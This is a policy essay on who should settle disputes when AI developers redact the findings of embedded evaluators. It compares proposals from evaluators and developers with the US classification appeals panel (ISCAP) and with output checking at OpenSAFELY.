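The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to allow the release of findings and evidence. The only exception is a time-limited redaction process to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

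The letter also calls for prompt and unfiltered communication with companies' boards, and for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. It says that conditions like these should be standardised and enforced, but it does not name anyone to decide whether an interest is critical. The time limit could mean either that the developer must object by a deadline or that the redactions themselves expire.

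Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by developers and report the results publicly. This might reduce disputes, because both sides would know in advance which claim the report will address. But the evidence for or against a claim can still be confidential.

Apollo Research's fallback in its pilot with OpenAI is the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

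In its September principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication. This covers when a finding may be published, but not who decides whether it may be. OpenAI went further in November by including a section on oversight and dispute resolution in the protocols for its pilot. Transluce describes a route for taking publication disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, whereas the independent researchers' proposals offer nowhere to take them. However, the Committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

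### The proposals compared

The entries on appointment and payment for arbitration and the skilled panel describe the existing practices on which those proposals draw.

| Proposal | Who decides | Correctness or publication | Does the decision bind? | Who appoints | Who pays | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: arbitration | An arbitrator | Mainly correctness | Yes, if the contract provides for it | Usually both sides | Usually both sides | The form of escalation; arbitration is only an example |
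| Kalkar and colleagues: skilled panel | A panel of experts | Correctness | Not in the British model; the regulator decides | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm under review | How to protect proprietary information in published findings |
| Charnock and colleagues: redaction rights | The developer, within narrow limits | Publication | Yes, but the evaluator may object publicly | No separate body | No separate cost | Who enforces the limits |
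| Charnock and colleagues: escalation | A senior employee, then the board, then a government body | Neither; it concerns unsafe practices | Depends on each body's existing powers | The developer or the government | The developer or the government | When a concern is serious enough |
| AI Evaluator Forum: minimum conditions | The evaluator, subject to limited redactions | Publication | No ruling | No separate body | No separate cost | Who judges whether an interest is "critical" |
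| Apollo Research: terms with OpenAI | OpenAI, in practice | Publication | Yes, but Apollo may explain the limits | No separate body | No separate cost | Who checks OpenAI's reasons |
| OpenAI's process with Transluce | OpenAI's executives, then its Safety and Security Committee | Publication | The Committee has no stated power to restore a passage | OpenAI's side | OpenAI's side | Any deadline |

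Four of the seven rows concern publication, but only the last of these involves referring disagreements to a higher body, a committee that is not neutral. The two proposals with a neutral decision-maker are mainly about correctness. A neutral ruling on redactions would require combining the two kinds of proposal, for example by adding an arbitrator to the narrow redaction rights that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

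The combination is plausible, since the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can already overrule a US government agency that wants to keep a document classified. However, the panel's members belong to the same government as the agency, whereas an arbiter of AI evaluation disputes would overrule a private company.

### Would clear contract terms be enough?

The simplest objection to an arbiter is that a good contract makes one unnecessary. Evaluators have won better terms since 2025 without an arbiter. Such terms also take little effort to draft, particularly if evaluators use a common template. An arbiter would need them anyway as a standard for deciding disputes.

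But someone must apply the terms to a particular passage. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The Forum's narrower list covers critical interests in intellectual property but has no general category for commercial sensitivity.

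Anthropic redacted a commercially sensitive passage from its sabotage report and mislabelled it as intellectual property. Anthropic's proposed categories would allow that redaction, but the Forum's probably would not, unless the passage also threatened security or another listed interest. Narrower wording would have settled the case, but only after METR had established that the label was wrong.

The dispute over the November redactions would be harder to settle from the wording of the Forum's list alone. Trade secrets usually count as intellectual property, but honest readers could disagree about whether METR's bottleneck analysis contained any.

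Contracts also do little about an evaluator's wish to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, partly because it cannot address how the prospect of future access influences present evaluations. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will end the invitations, and so writes a favourable one. Such an evaluator would not insist on a contractual right to object.

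An arbiter alone would not solve the problem, since an evaluator afraid of upsetting a developer may not complain to an arbiter about redactions. It would help more if material redactions went to the arbiter automatically, because the evaluator would not have to choose between protesting and staying on good terms with the developer.

### Delay and another holder of secrets

An extra stage of review takes time, and AI findings go out of date quickly. If reports are quarterly, a three-month dispute would end at about the time the next report came out. Even without an arbiter, Charnock and colleagues expect detailed reports to take longer than summaries because the two sides have more evidence to discuss.

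Much of this delay is avoidable. An evaluator can publish the undisputed parts at once and leave only the contested passages to the arbiter. A deadline would also help, provided a default rule covers passages that nobody has decided on in time. If the default is to leave the passage out, the developer gains from every delay. An arbiter with a fixed timetable could even be faster than OpenAI's present process.

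Not every disagreement needs a ruling. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the company agreed to two further visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts, and the work took six days. The additional evidence probably improved the report's accuracy more than an outside judge could have.

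The concern about secrecy is stronger, because an arbiter has to read the passages that the developer most wants to protect. Those passages could leak, and sharing them also carries a legal risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company shares board minutes, incident reports or unredacted reports, a court may be able to compel their disclosure.

Several safeguards proposed for evaluators would also work for an arbiter. An arbiter could read the material in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, and take no copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive information to part of an audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Restricted access seems more promising than an AI summary, which would be a poor basis for a ruling on redactions because the dispute is often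 about a detail that a summary would leave out.

An arbiter would also need to see far less than an evaluator does, only the disputed passages and enough context to tell whether they are material. British law makes it a criminal offence for a skilled person to disclose a firm's confidential information without authority. But a private arbiter could promise secrecy only by contract, which might not protect legally privileged documents from a court, so developers would have good reason to keep their lawyers' advice out of the process.

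### Would developers grant less access?

The most serious objection, raised in the November assessment, is that developers would show evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues similarly expect developers to become less willing to volunteer as the required disclosure increases, which is why they consider an exit clause. Their expectation is plausible, but it is a judgment about incentives, not a measured effect.

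NPR reported a gap between the access OpenAI promised and the access it gave in its pilot. This gives some support to the objection that developers would restrict access if they faced an arbiter, because it shows how freely a developer can adjust access. But OpenAI set those limits without a neutral arbiter in place, so evaluators who give up the idea of an arbiter to protect their access may lose it anyway.

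Developers could also benefit from an arbiter. If a neutral reader who had seen the evidence had ruled for Anthropic, that ruling would have been a much stronger reply to the Commons committee than Anthropic's own letter. A company that redacts carefully should expect to win most of its cases, so an arbiter should deter careless redactors more than careful ones. No developer has yet proposed a neutral arbiter.

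The objection would weaken if developers were required to give evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and that a bill before the US Congress would require assessments every six months. A developer under such a duty could still interpret it narrowly, but could not respond to an unwelcome ruling by ending the assessments. Until such duties apply, any arbiter with power over redactions will need the consent of the developers it might overrule.

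## How the US classification appeals panel overrules agencies

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can overrule an agency without its consent. If the CIA refuses to release a classified document, the person who asked for it can eventually appeal to the panel, whose members read the document and vote. The panel has released at least some of what the agency withheld in about three-quarters of the documents it has decided. It is so far behind that appeals routinely wait more than a decade.

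US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release could damage national security. The President sets the rules by executive order, an instruction that binds government agencies. The current order, Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But each agency applies the rules to its own secrets, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer that redacts a report about itself.

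### A panel of officials from the agencies it reviews

President Clinton created ISCAP by executive order in April 1995, and it first met in May 1996, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. Six bodies each appoint a member: the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the President's National Security Advisor. The CIA has a seventh vote, but only on information it originated.

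The panel's members must be senior federal officials, so nobody from outside the government votes. The President picks the chair from among the members. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supplies the staff, and its director serves as the panel's executive secretary.

ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2003-ISCAP Bylaws* (2012) sets out the panel's voting rules. A meeting needs at least five members, each with one vote. Overruling an agency takes a majority of the members present, so abstentions and ties favour the agency. With all six regular members present, an appellant needs four votes.

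The bylaws do not require members to recuse themselves from cases involving their own agency's secrets. An agency can argue its case through its member on the panel, but it cannot win with that member's vote alone. Aftergood (2009) pointed out in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* that whenever the panel released a document, it was in effect overruling one of its own members' agencies.

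An agency head who loses has 60 days to ask the President, through the National Security Advisor, to overturn the panel's decision. The information stays classified in the meantime. Unless the President overturns it, the decision is final and binds the whole government, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

### One appeal, from request to release

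In fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), the panel released a series of documents from the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had kept all of them classified in full. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists the case as appeal 2014-030, meaning it was the thirtieth appeal to reach the panel in fiscal 2014, so the appellant waited about ten years.

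A case like this begins with a request for mandatory declassification review, in which a member of the public asks an agency to reconsider whether a record should stay classified. The request must describe the record well enough for the agency to find it. If the agency refuses, the requester first appeals within the agency. The requester can go to ISCAP after losing that appeal, or after waiting 180 days without an answer to it. A requester whose initial request goes unanswered for a year can skip the agency appeal. In each case the requester has 60 days to file.

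The staff check that the appeal is valid and ask the agency for the documents. They may also talk to both sides about narrowing the dispute. Once they have the material, they prepare a briefing book for the liaisons, officials chosen by the member agencies to do the detailed work.

The liaisons discuss the documents at meetings and consult specialists in their own agencies. They can also invite experts from the agencies to explain a point. They compare the text with what the government has already released, because a fact may look dangerous on its own even though it has already appeared in an official history. The members then vote to uphold the agency, overrule it in whole or in part, or send the case back.

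If the members vote for release, the staff wait 60 days, during which the agency head may appeal to the President, and then post the documents online. If the members uphold the agency, the public gets only a notice of the decision, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions*.

The procedure is stricter with requesters than with agencies. In December 2023, the panel rejected an appeal because it was filed too late (ISCAP, 2023). The requester had appealed to the FBI in August 2021 and received no answer within the 180-day limit. The requester then had 60 days, starting in February 2022, to appeal to the panel, and missed that deadline. The FBI was able to keep withholding its documents even though it had missed its own deadline.

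### Insiders' challenges and outsiders' requests

The Laos documents came to the panel through a request from the public. ISCAP also hears classification challenges from people who are authorised to hold the information and believe in good faith that it should be unclassified or classified at a different level. A challenger must first complain to the agency, which has 120 days to respond and then 90 days to answer an internal appeal.

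An AI evaluator is like a challenger. METR has read the passages that Anthropic removed from its November report and could tell an arbiter exactly why it thought one of them harmless. A member of the public who requests a document is more like the report's readers, or the Commons committee, who know roughly what is missing but have to ask for it without having seen it.

Challenges are rare. ISOO (2024) reported that in fiscal 2023 the panel received one, which it closed because the challenge did not meet the requirements, and decided none. In fiscal 2024 it decided one. Over the same two years it decided 32 appeals from the public. The panel gives challenges priority, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log*, so a backlog does not explain the small number.

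Possible explanations for the few insider appeals include agencies settling most challenges themselves and employees hesitating to take their own agency to an outside panel. Evaluators who hope a developer will invite them back would recognize that hesitation. ISCAP's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a right of appeal for insiders may produce very few appeals.

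The one challenge decided in fiscal 2024 came from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel agreed with the agency that the information was classified, but told it to mark the individual portions more precisely. An arbiter for AI evaluation findings could similarly tell a developer to cut less when it has a good reason to remove a sentence but has removed the whole page.

The comparison between challengers and evaluators is limited because a challenger disputes the classification of somebody else's document, while an evaluator wants to publish its own report, which the developer has reviewed under a confidentiality agreement. The closest government equivalent to an evaluator is a former official who has signed a secrecy agreement and must submit a manuscript for review before publishing it. ISCAP does not hear disputes over such reviews, because its 2012 bylaws exclude information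 that has gone through prepublication review or another process under a nondisclosure agreement. The earlier version, *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel Bylaws*, contained no such exclusion.

ISCAP's record comes almost entirely from outsiders' requests for old government files. It shows how officials vote on releasing another agency's secrets, but it includes hardly any of the kinds of disputes that an arbiter for AI evaluation findings would mostly hear.

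### What the reversal rate means

By the end of fiscal 2015 the panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents, according to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research organisation. The panel had released more of the text in over 1,800 of them, including 694 that it released in full.

The proportions barely changed over the next four years. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the panel decided on 3,168 documents from 1996 to 2019. It released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency on the other 803.

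Single years vary much more. In fiscal 2019 the panel upheld the agency on 41 of 88 documents, or 47%. In fiscal 2024 it did so on 7 of 33, or 21%, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part. With so few documents, one large appeal can change a year's result.

In an early case in 1998, the panel ordered the full release of a memorandum whose substance defence agencies were still withholding after more than thirty years. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, had written it to Johnson in September 1964 about authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency.

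Aftergood took the high reversal rate as a sign that agencies' routine classification decisions are often poor, and that it helps to let someone outside the originating agency declassify documents. The reversals support the point about outside power well, since the agencies had refused to release these documents and presumably would have kept refusing. They are weaker evidence about routine decisions, because the documents that reach the panel are not a fair sample of what agencies keep secret.

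Requesters choose which refusals to appeal. *Unredacted* advises them to let small deletions go, because each appeal uses scarce staff time. Requesters who follow this advice appeal the refusals that look least reasonable. The panel's reputation for fairness also attracts requesters who think they have a good case.

Some requesters are also better than others at choosing what to appeal. From 2015 to 2019, the three people who received the most documents from the panel had appealed for 412 between them, and the panel released 363 (88%) in full or in part. The rate for all documents since 1996 is 75%. The three people's success rates ranged from 69% to 96%, so experience alone does not explain the difference.

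The panel then chooses which appeals to take first. It considers how long each has been pending, but it may also favour a first-time appellant or an issue it has not decided before. Most of the documents are decades old, and a negotiating position from 1961 is much easier to release than one from last year, even if the agency was right to classify it at the time.

The panel's counting method may also make its decisions look more generous than they are. A document counts as released in part whether the panel restores one sentence or nearly everything. In fiscal 2024 the panel released 61% of the documents in full, but these made up only 32% of the pages. The six documents released in part were much longer, and the totals do not show how much of them is still blacked out.

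The reversals still matter to the people who wanted the documents, but someone designing an arbiter for AI evaluations should not expect it to overrule developers three times out of four. The rate might be higher if evaluators appealed only the worst redactions, even if most redactions were reasonable, and much lower if every material redaction went to the arbiter automatically.

### The intelligence director's power to block release

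The panel's authority over the CIA was in dispute almost from the start. In March 1999 the Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA and had a seat on the panel, wrote to the other members' departments to contest the panel's power to review his refusal to release certain documents. He accepted that it could review his classification decisions in general. But he argued that his judgment was conclusive in decisions about intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques the CIA uses to get information, and that in those cases the panel could check only that he had made a decision.

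This would have left the panel little to decide in many CIA cases, since an intelligence agency can connect much of what it knows to a source or method. The director relied on the National Security Act of 1947, which required him to protect sources and methods from "unauthorized disclosure".

ISOO and the National Archives took the opposite view, and the dispute went to the Justice Department office that settles legal questions within the government. Moss (1999), in *ISCAP Jurisdiction Over Classification Decisions by the Director of Central Intelligence*, decided for the panel. The executive order made all classified information subject to review, with a few exceptions that did not cover sources and methods in general. The 1947 Act did not stop the panel either, because the power to control national security information belongs to the President and the panel acts on the President's behalf,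 so any disclosure it orders is authorised. A director who disagreed could appeal to the President like anyone else. The opinion became public in January 2001 (Secrecy News, *Justice Dept Rebuffed CIA Secrecy Claims in 1999*, 2001).

The director lost the legal argument, but in March 2003 President George W. Bush amended the executive order, which gave him most of what he had wanted. If the panel voted to release information that the director owned or controlled, the director could now keep it classified by notifying the panel of a formal objection. The panel, or the head of an agency represented on it, could then ask the President to reverse the director's decision.

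The President still had the final say. Before the 2003 amendment, a director who lost a vote had to persuade the President to intervene, whereas afterwards the panel had to do so. The information therefore stayed secret if the panel decided that one old document was not worth the President's time. If the panel heard nothing from the director within 60 days, or 90 with an extension, the information was to be declassified, subject to any appeal to the President.

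Executive Order 13526 removed the blocking power in December 2009 and gave the CIA its current temporary vote instead. The CIA can argue and vote on cases involving its own information but cannot override the result. While the blocking power existed, the panel still released more text in most of the documents it reviewed, so the power did not cripple it. But that record covers documents from every agency and shows little about what happened to the CIA's.

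AI developers might well ask for a similar exception. A company could accept an arbiter's rulings on commercial information but insist on keeping the final decision about security, where a mistake could help an attacker. That would be a reasonable request, but the CIA's experience suggests how broad the exception could become. Nearly everything about a frontier model has some connection with security, much as nearly everything the CIA knows has some connection with a source. An evaluator would also have no equivalent of the President to whom it could appeal a disputed case.

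### Why more than 1,200 appeals are waiting

ISCAP has never reviewed many documents in a year, but it used to have a much shorter queue.

| Fiscal year | Public appeals received | Public appeals decided | Appeals pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 1,286 |
| 2023 | 14 | 18 | Over 1,200 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | About 1,200 |

In August 2026 the number was still above 1,200. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* reports that later that month the panel released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime FBI director. The panel had received the appeal in fiscal 2008.

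More than half of the pending appeals were filed because an agency missed a deadline. In many of these cases, the requester heard nothing for a year and was then entitled to appeal directly to ISCAP, although no agency has yet refused to release anything. As a result, ISCAP, which was meant to correct agencies' decisions, is now the first body expected to decide hundreds of requests.

Agencies also hold up appeals that the panel has accepted. According to a 2024 analysis on the legal research site LLRX, about 400 appeals were waiting for agencies to send the documents, and 290 of these dated from before 2018. The panel cannot vote on documents it has not received, and it had no effective penalty for agencies that were slow to send them.

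Three researchers filed 69% of the 1,195 pending appeals that LLRX counted. A retired Air Force officer filed 424, a historian at the National Security Archive 269, and a third researcher 127. According to LLRX, the process mainly serves people who can wait, such as historians, while the delays largely rule it out for journalists. One drawback of this limited group of users is that the panel considers a narrower range of issues.

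It would be unfair to blame the researchers for the backlog. They are using a right the executive order gives them, often because an agency ignored their request. But they have little to lose by appealing and no reason to withdraw. When the panel's staff asked appellants in 2019 whether they were still interested in their cases, none gave up an appeal.

ISCAP's capacity has fallen too. In 2019 its staff listed a small workforce, budget limits and a government shutdown among their difficulties. Two staff members with at least ten years' experience each left that June. Many of the secure rooms where officials must read classified documents closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the panel decided fewer appeals in fiscal 2024 than in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

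The panel decided 32 appeals in fiscal 2023 and 2024, an average of 16 a year, and received 48 new ones. At 16 a year, it would need 75 years to clear a queue of 1,200, even if nobody filed another appeal.

The queue got shorter only because the staff also closed 73 appeals that were invalid or withdrawn. Counting these closures, the queue shrank by about 28 appeals a year and would take roughly 42 years to clear at that rate. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the staff will eventually run out of appeals they can close without a decision. Even if the panel returned to its 2010 rate of 49 decisions a year and received no new appeals, it would need more than 24 years.

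### What the August 2026 reforms change

On 17 August 2026 ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed a notice intended to reduce the backlog and make agencies follow the panel's decisions. The notice (ISOO, 2026) gives the panel's staff 30 days to tell an agency about a new appeal. The agency then has 60 days to send what the panel needs, or to explain why it has not and say when it will.

The panel will also look for appeals the agency has never answered, and vote on whether to send them back. An agency that failed to answer the original request within a year gets another year. If it failed to answer an internal appeal within 180 days, it gets another 180 days. There are 30 extra days in each case for notification.

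Sending cases back makes sense, because the agency knows its documents best and should have reviewed them in the first place. If agencies resolved all of these appeals to the requesters' satisfaction, the queue would fall by more than half, but the panel would still need nearly forty years to decide the remaining 600 or so appeals at its recent pace.

Agencies that missed the first deadline may also miss the second. Under the notice, the staff will track these cases and keep them on the panel's list, but the notice sets no penalty and does not provide for releasing the documents if the agency again fails to answer. A requester who has already waited ten years may have to wait another year.

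The rules on precedent could do more to extend the influence of ISCAP's decisions. A court's judgment usually affects later cases because people can read the reasons and lower courts have to follow them. ISCAP's decisions have had much less influence. Its first chair, Roslyn Mazer, hoped in 1999 that they would affect "many thousands of documents" beyond those the panel saw. But the executive order told agencies only to "consider" the panel's decisions, and *Unredacted* found it hard to tell whether the CIA or the Defense Department had changed anything in response. LLRX added that the panel published no real opinions explaining its decisions, so an agency that wanted to follow them would have had to work out the reasons itself.

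Under the notice, agencies must update their classification guides, the manuals that tell officials what to keep secret, to reflect the panel's decisions. They must also tell the panel about other pending appeals that a decision might affect. The staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have made the changes, and ISOO's inspectors will check the guides. The panel will look in particular for appeals that raise a common question, so that one decision can settle several.

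Checks seem necessary, since eight of the nine classification guides ISOO examined in fiscal 2024 fell short of the executive order's requirements in some way. It is too early to know whether the new checks will work, because agencies have had less than four months to respond.

The panel already had one way to influence many documents at once. Historically valuable records normally lose their classification after 25 years unless the panel has approved an exemption for the agency. In a review that ended in August 2019, the panel went through the declassification guides of 23 agencies, checking what damage the release of each item would do and whether its description was specific enough. It approved all 23 after tightening many of them. An official who wants to keep an older record secret now has to show both that the guide exempts the information and that its release would do damage.

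Anthropic's agreement with METR also allows redactions only in categories fixed in advance, but the two parties agreed on the categories between themselves. An arbiter that reviewed such categories before an assessment began could prevent many disputes about individual passages. It would not need to see anything confidential, and neither side would yet know which findings would be awkward.

### What would and would not carry over to AI

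ISCAP's members are officials whose own departments keep secrets and might lose the next vote, and some have spent their careers in intelligence or defence. They still vote to release more text in most of the documents they review. An AI arbiter could therefore include people with security backgrounds without automatically siding with developers.

An AI panel could not copy the classification panel's membership. The State Department and the CIA are not commercial competitors, so a State Department representative gains no commercial advantage from reading a CIA document. A panel of AI developers would have OpenAI's staff reading Anthropic's training methods. The members would have to come from somewhere else, which makes appointing them harder.

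ISCAP's test would also need to change for AI disputes. The panel mainly asks whether release would damage national security, and the executive order bars classifying information to restrain competition. Private companies, however, are usually entitled to protect their trade secrets from competitors, so an AI arbiter would have to weigh commercial loss against the public's need for evidence. ISCAP's decisions offer little guidance on how to do that.

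The documents also differ in age, so an arbiter might reasonably be more cautious about a developer's current research than ISCAP is about records on Laos in 1961. The arbiter would also have to decide far more quickly. A historian may still be able to use a document released ten years late, but an AI finding would be long out of date by then.

An arbiter for AI evaluation disputes would have some advantages in speed over ISCAP. It would receive far fewer cases, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, while ISCAP handles disputes over decades of government records. It also would not have to wait for the developer to find documents, because the evaluator would already have written the disputed passage. But it would still need an enforceable deadline. Under ISCAP's rules, information stays secret until somebody decides, which has made delay very convenient for agencies.

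The largest difference is the source of the panel's power. Everyone involved in an ISCAP decision, except the requester, works for the same government and answers to the same President. Moss's opinion depended on this, since the panel could overrule the CIA's director only by exercising the President's authority over both. An agency head who ignored a ruling would be defying the President. Anthropic and METR have no common superior. Unless a law gave the arbiter its powers, a developer that ignored it would at most be breaking a contract.

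ISCAP looks more like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than an independent arbiter, in that both belong to the organisation whose secrets are in dispute. Unlike the committee, ISCAP can order the release of a passage.

OpenAI could give the committee that power without waiting for a new institution or law. ISCAP's history suggests that even an internal body may overrule managers fairly often if it has the authority. The effect would probably be weaker inside a company. The departments on ISCAP have different interests, so the State Department may lose nothing when the CIA has to release a document. The members of a company's committee all serve the same company, which a damaging disclosure would hurt.

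## How secure research environments separate output checkers from data owners

A secure research environment is a closed computing system in which researchers analyse sensitive data, such as medical or tax records. Before a result leaves the system, an output checker makes sure it doesn't reveal protected information about a person or business. The output checkers at OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, were receiving more than 40 requests a month by late 2022 and answered most of them within a week. By comparison, the US Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) decides about 16 appeals a year.

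Output checkers are an attractive model for AI evaluation because they are supposed to have no stake in what the research concludes. At OpenSAFELY they also work for a different organisation from the one that controls the data. But some environments belong to the data owner, and even at OpenSAFELY a government department must approve a paper before the researchers may publish it.

### The four roles

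The data owner decides who may use the data and for what purpose. The operator runs the computing system, the researcher analyses the data, and the output checker decides which results may leave the system. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

OpenSAFELY covers the GP records of more than 58 million people. According to its *OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, NHS England is the "data controller", the organisation legally responsible for how others use the records. It commissions the Bennett Institute, a data science group at the University of Oxford, to run the platform. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes how the records stay on the servers of the companies that supply GPs' record systems. Researchers send code to run on those servers and see only the tables, charts and other summaries it produces. The output checkers see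 the same summaries and never the patients' records.

In an embedded assessment of an AI developer, the evaluator is in the researcher's position. The developer usually fills the other three roles, since it owns the confidential information, runs the systems that hold it and decides what may leave.

### From request to release

Suppose a researcher has counted the patients with a rare heart condition in each age group and wants to publish the table in a paper. The researcher opens the table in Airlock, the software through which OpenSAFELY releases files, and hides or rounds any numbers small enough to identify an individual. The researcher then submits a written request, which must give the reason for releasing each file and describe the steps taken to protect patients, according to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025).

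Two trained checkers then review the table independently. Some checkers are also researchers on the platform, so the software stops them from reviewing their own requests, according to OpenSAFELY's *About Airlock*. Each checker either approves the file or asks for changes, which they must explain in a comment. Once both have submitted their reviews, they compare votes. If they disagree, they have to discuss the file and reach agreement, with no third person to break a tie, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review a request*. They can then release the files, return them for correction or, in rare cases, permanently reject the whole request. The Bennett Institute (2025) keeps an audit trail that includes the checkers' requests for changes and the researchers' replies.

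Every researcher on the platform takes a course in handling confidential data. Checkers take another course, designed by specialists at the University of the West of England, which also covers how to respond when someone is unhappy about a rejection. They must then pass an assessment made up of sample requests and an essay-style question.

Output checking is fast. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022. The checkers answered 91% of them within seven days and 49% within two. They also timed their work on 75 of the later requests, spending under 30 minutes on about 95% of them and under ten minutes on about 55%.

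These figures slightly understate how long researchers wait, because they only measure the time until the checkers' first response. A researcher who has to correct a table and resubmit it waits longer. Hard cases also take much more work than the average review. The few reviews that lasted between 30 and 40 minutes took just over 30% of the checkers' time.

Many rejections stem from problems with the request rather than a dangerous result. According to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, about 30% come from numbers the researcher forgot to round and about 20% from small counts left visible. But about 25% happen because the researcher explained the file too poorly for anyone to judge it, and another 20% because the underlying data was missing or the file was the wrong type.

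### How a hidden number can reappear

OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* sets the current rules for counts. The researcher hides any count of seven or fewer, recalculates the totals, and rounds the remaining counts to the nearest five. The invented figures below show why all three steps matter.

| Age | True count | Small count hidden, nothing else changed | All of OpenSAFELY's rules applied |
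|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 6 | [REDACTED] | [REDACTED] |
| 40–59 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| 60–79 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 80 and over | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 88 | 85 |

In the third column, the researcher has hidden the count of the six youngest patients but left the true total in place. Anyone can recover the missing number by subtraction: 88 − 23 − 41 − 18 = 6. In the last column, the total is the sum of only the visible rounded counts, so subtracting them leaves zero and reveals nothing about the hidden group.

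Rounding also protects against comparisons between tables. Suppose another table showed that 40 of the patients aged 60 to 79 were men. Both 40 and 41 are well above the threshold, but anyone who saw both could tell that exactly one woman in that age group has the condition, and somebody who knows her might work out who she is. After rounding, both tables show 40.

OpenSAFELY found that its rules for hiding and rounding small counts could undermine each other. It used to hide counts of five or fewer, so when researchers also rounded to the nearest five, a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. In September 2023, OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* raised the threshold to seven. The smallest count that can now appear is 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12.

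No rule can exclude every such combination. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020), in *Understanding output checking*, a study for the EU's statistical office Eurostat, call the problem theoretically unsolvable because a result might reveal something when combined with any other result, past or future. Statistical offices therefore compare each new result with a manageable set of earlier ones, such as recent results by the same researcher.

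AI evaluation reports have the same weakness. If one report gives a new training run's computing power as four times that of the last run, and another gives the figure for the last run, a competitor can calculate the figure for the new one. An arbiter would miss this if it judged each disputed passage in isolation, so it would need a record of what evaluators had already published about the developer.

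### Rules, exceptions and software

Under rules-based checking, a result that breaks a rule cannot be released from the secure environment, whatever the circumstances. This is simple, but a rule that suits one table may be absurd for another. For example, a zero can be very revealing if it shows that nobody in a small district earns more than a certain amount, but it can be harmless if it shows that no one born without an organ has developed cancer of that organ.

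Under principles-based checking, the rules are starting points and researchers can ask for exceptions. In the version that Green, Ritchie and Smith describe, the researcher has to show that the result reveals nothing confidential, that it is important to the work, and that such requests are rare. Importance only justifies asking a checker to spend time on an unusual case, and does not excuse a disclosure. OpenSAFELY is stricter than most about exceptions, but it also allows one if the result matters to the study's conclusions and the risk is very low.

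*SAFE Outputs*, guidance from the national institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), describes principles-based checking a little differently, as balancing the risk of disclosure against the usefulness of the result. Under this approach, an arbiter for AI findings could release a somewhat sensitive passage because the public badly needs it, whereas an arbiter who treated importance only as a reason for closer review would withhold it.

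Most European data centres said in 2020 that they used principles rather than rules. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) found that all rules-based services allow informal exceptions. These can damage a service's credibility and lead it to treat researchers unequally, so it seems better to write the exceptions down.

Software can do some of the routine work. SACRO, a free tool that several British environments helped to develop, works alongside the programs that researchers already use. A researcher adds the prefix "acro" to the usual command for a table, and the tool counts how many people each number is based on. It can also test whether one or two large contributors dominate a total, which would let a reader estimate a big company's sales from the figures for its town. It then marks the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review, and can hide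 or round numbers if the researcher wants.

*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that a pass means only that the result met the minimum checks. The tool does not compare tables with each other, so it could miss the woman in the example above. It also needs to recognise the researcher's commands. Elizabeth Green, who works on SACRO, reports that early trials outside the laboratory had problems with old software versions and with a common statistical command that the tool could not interpret.

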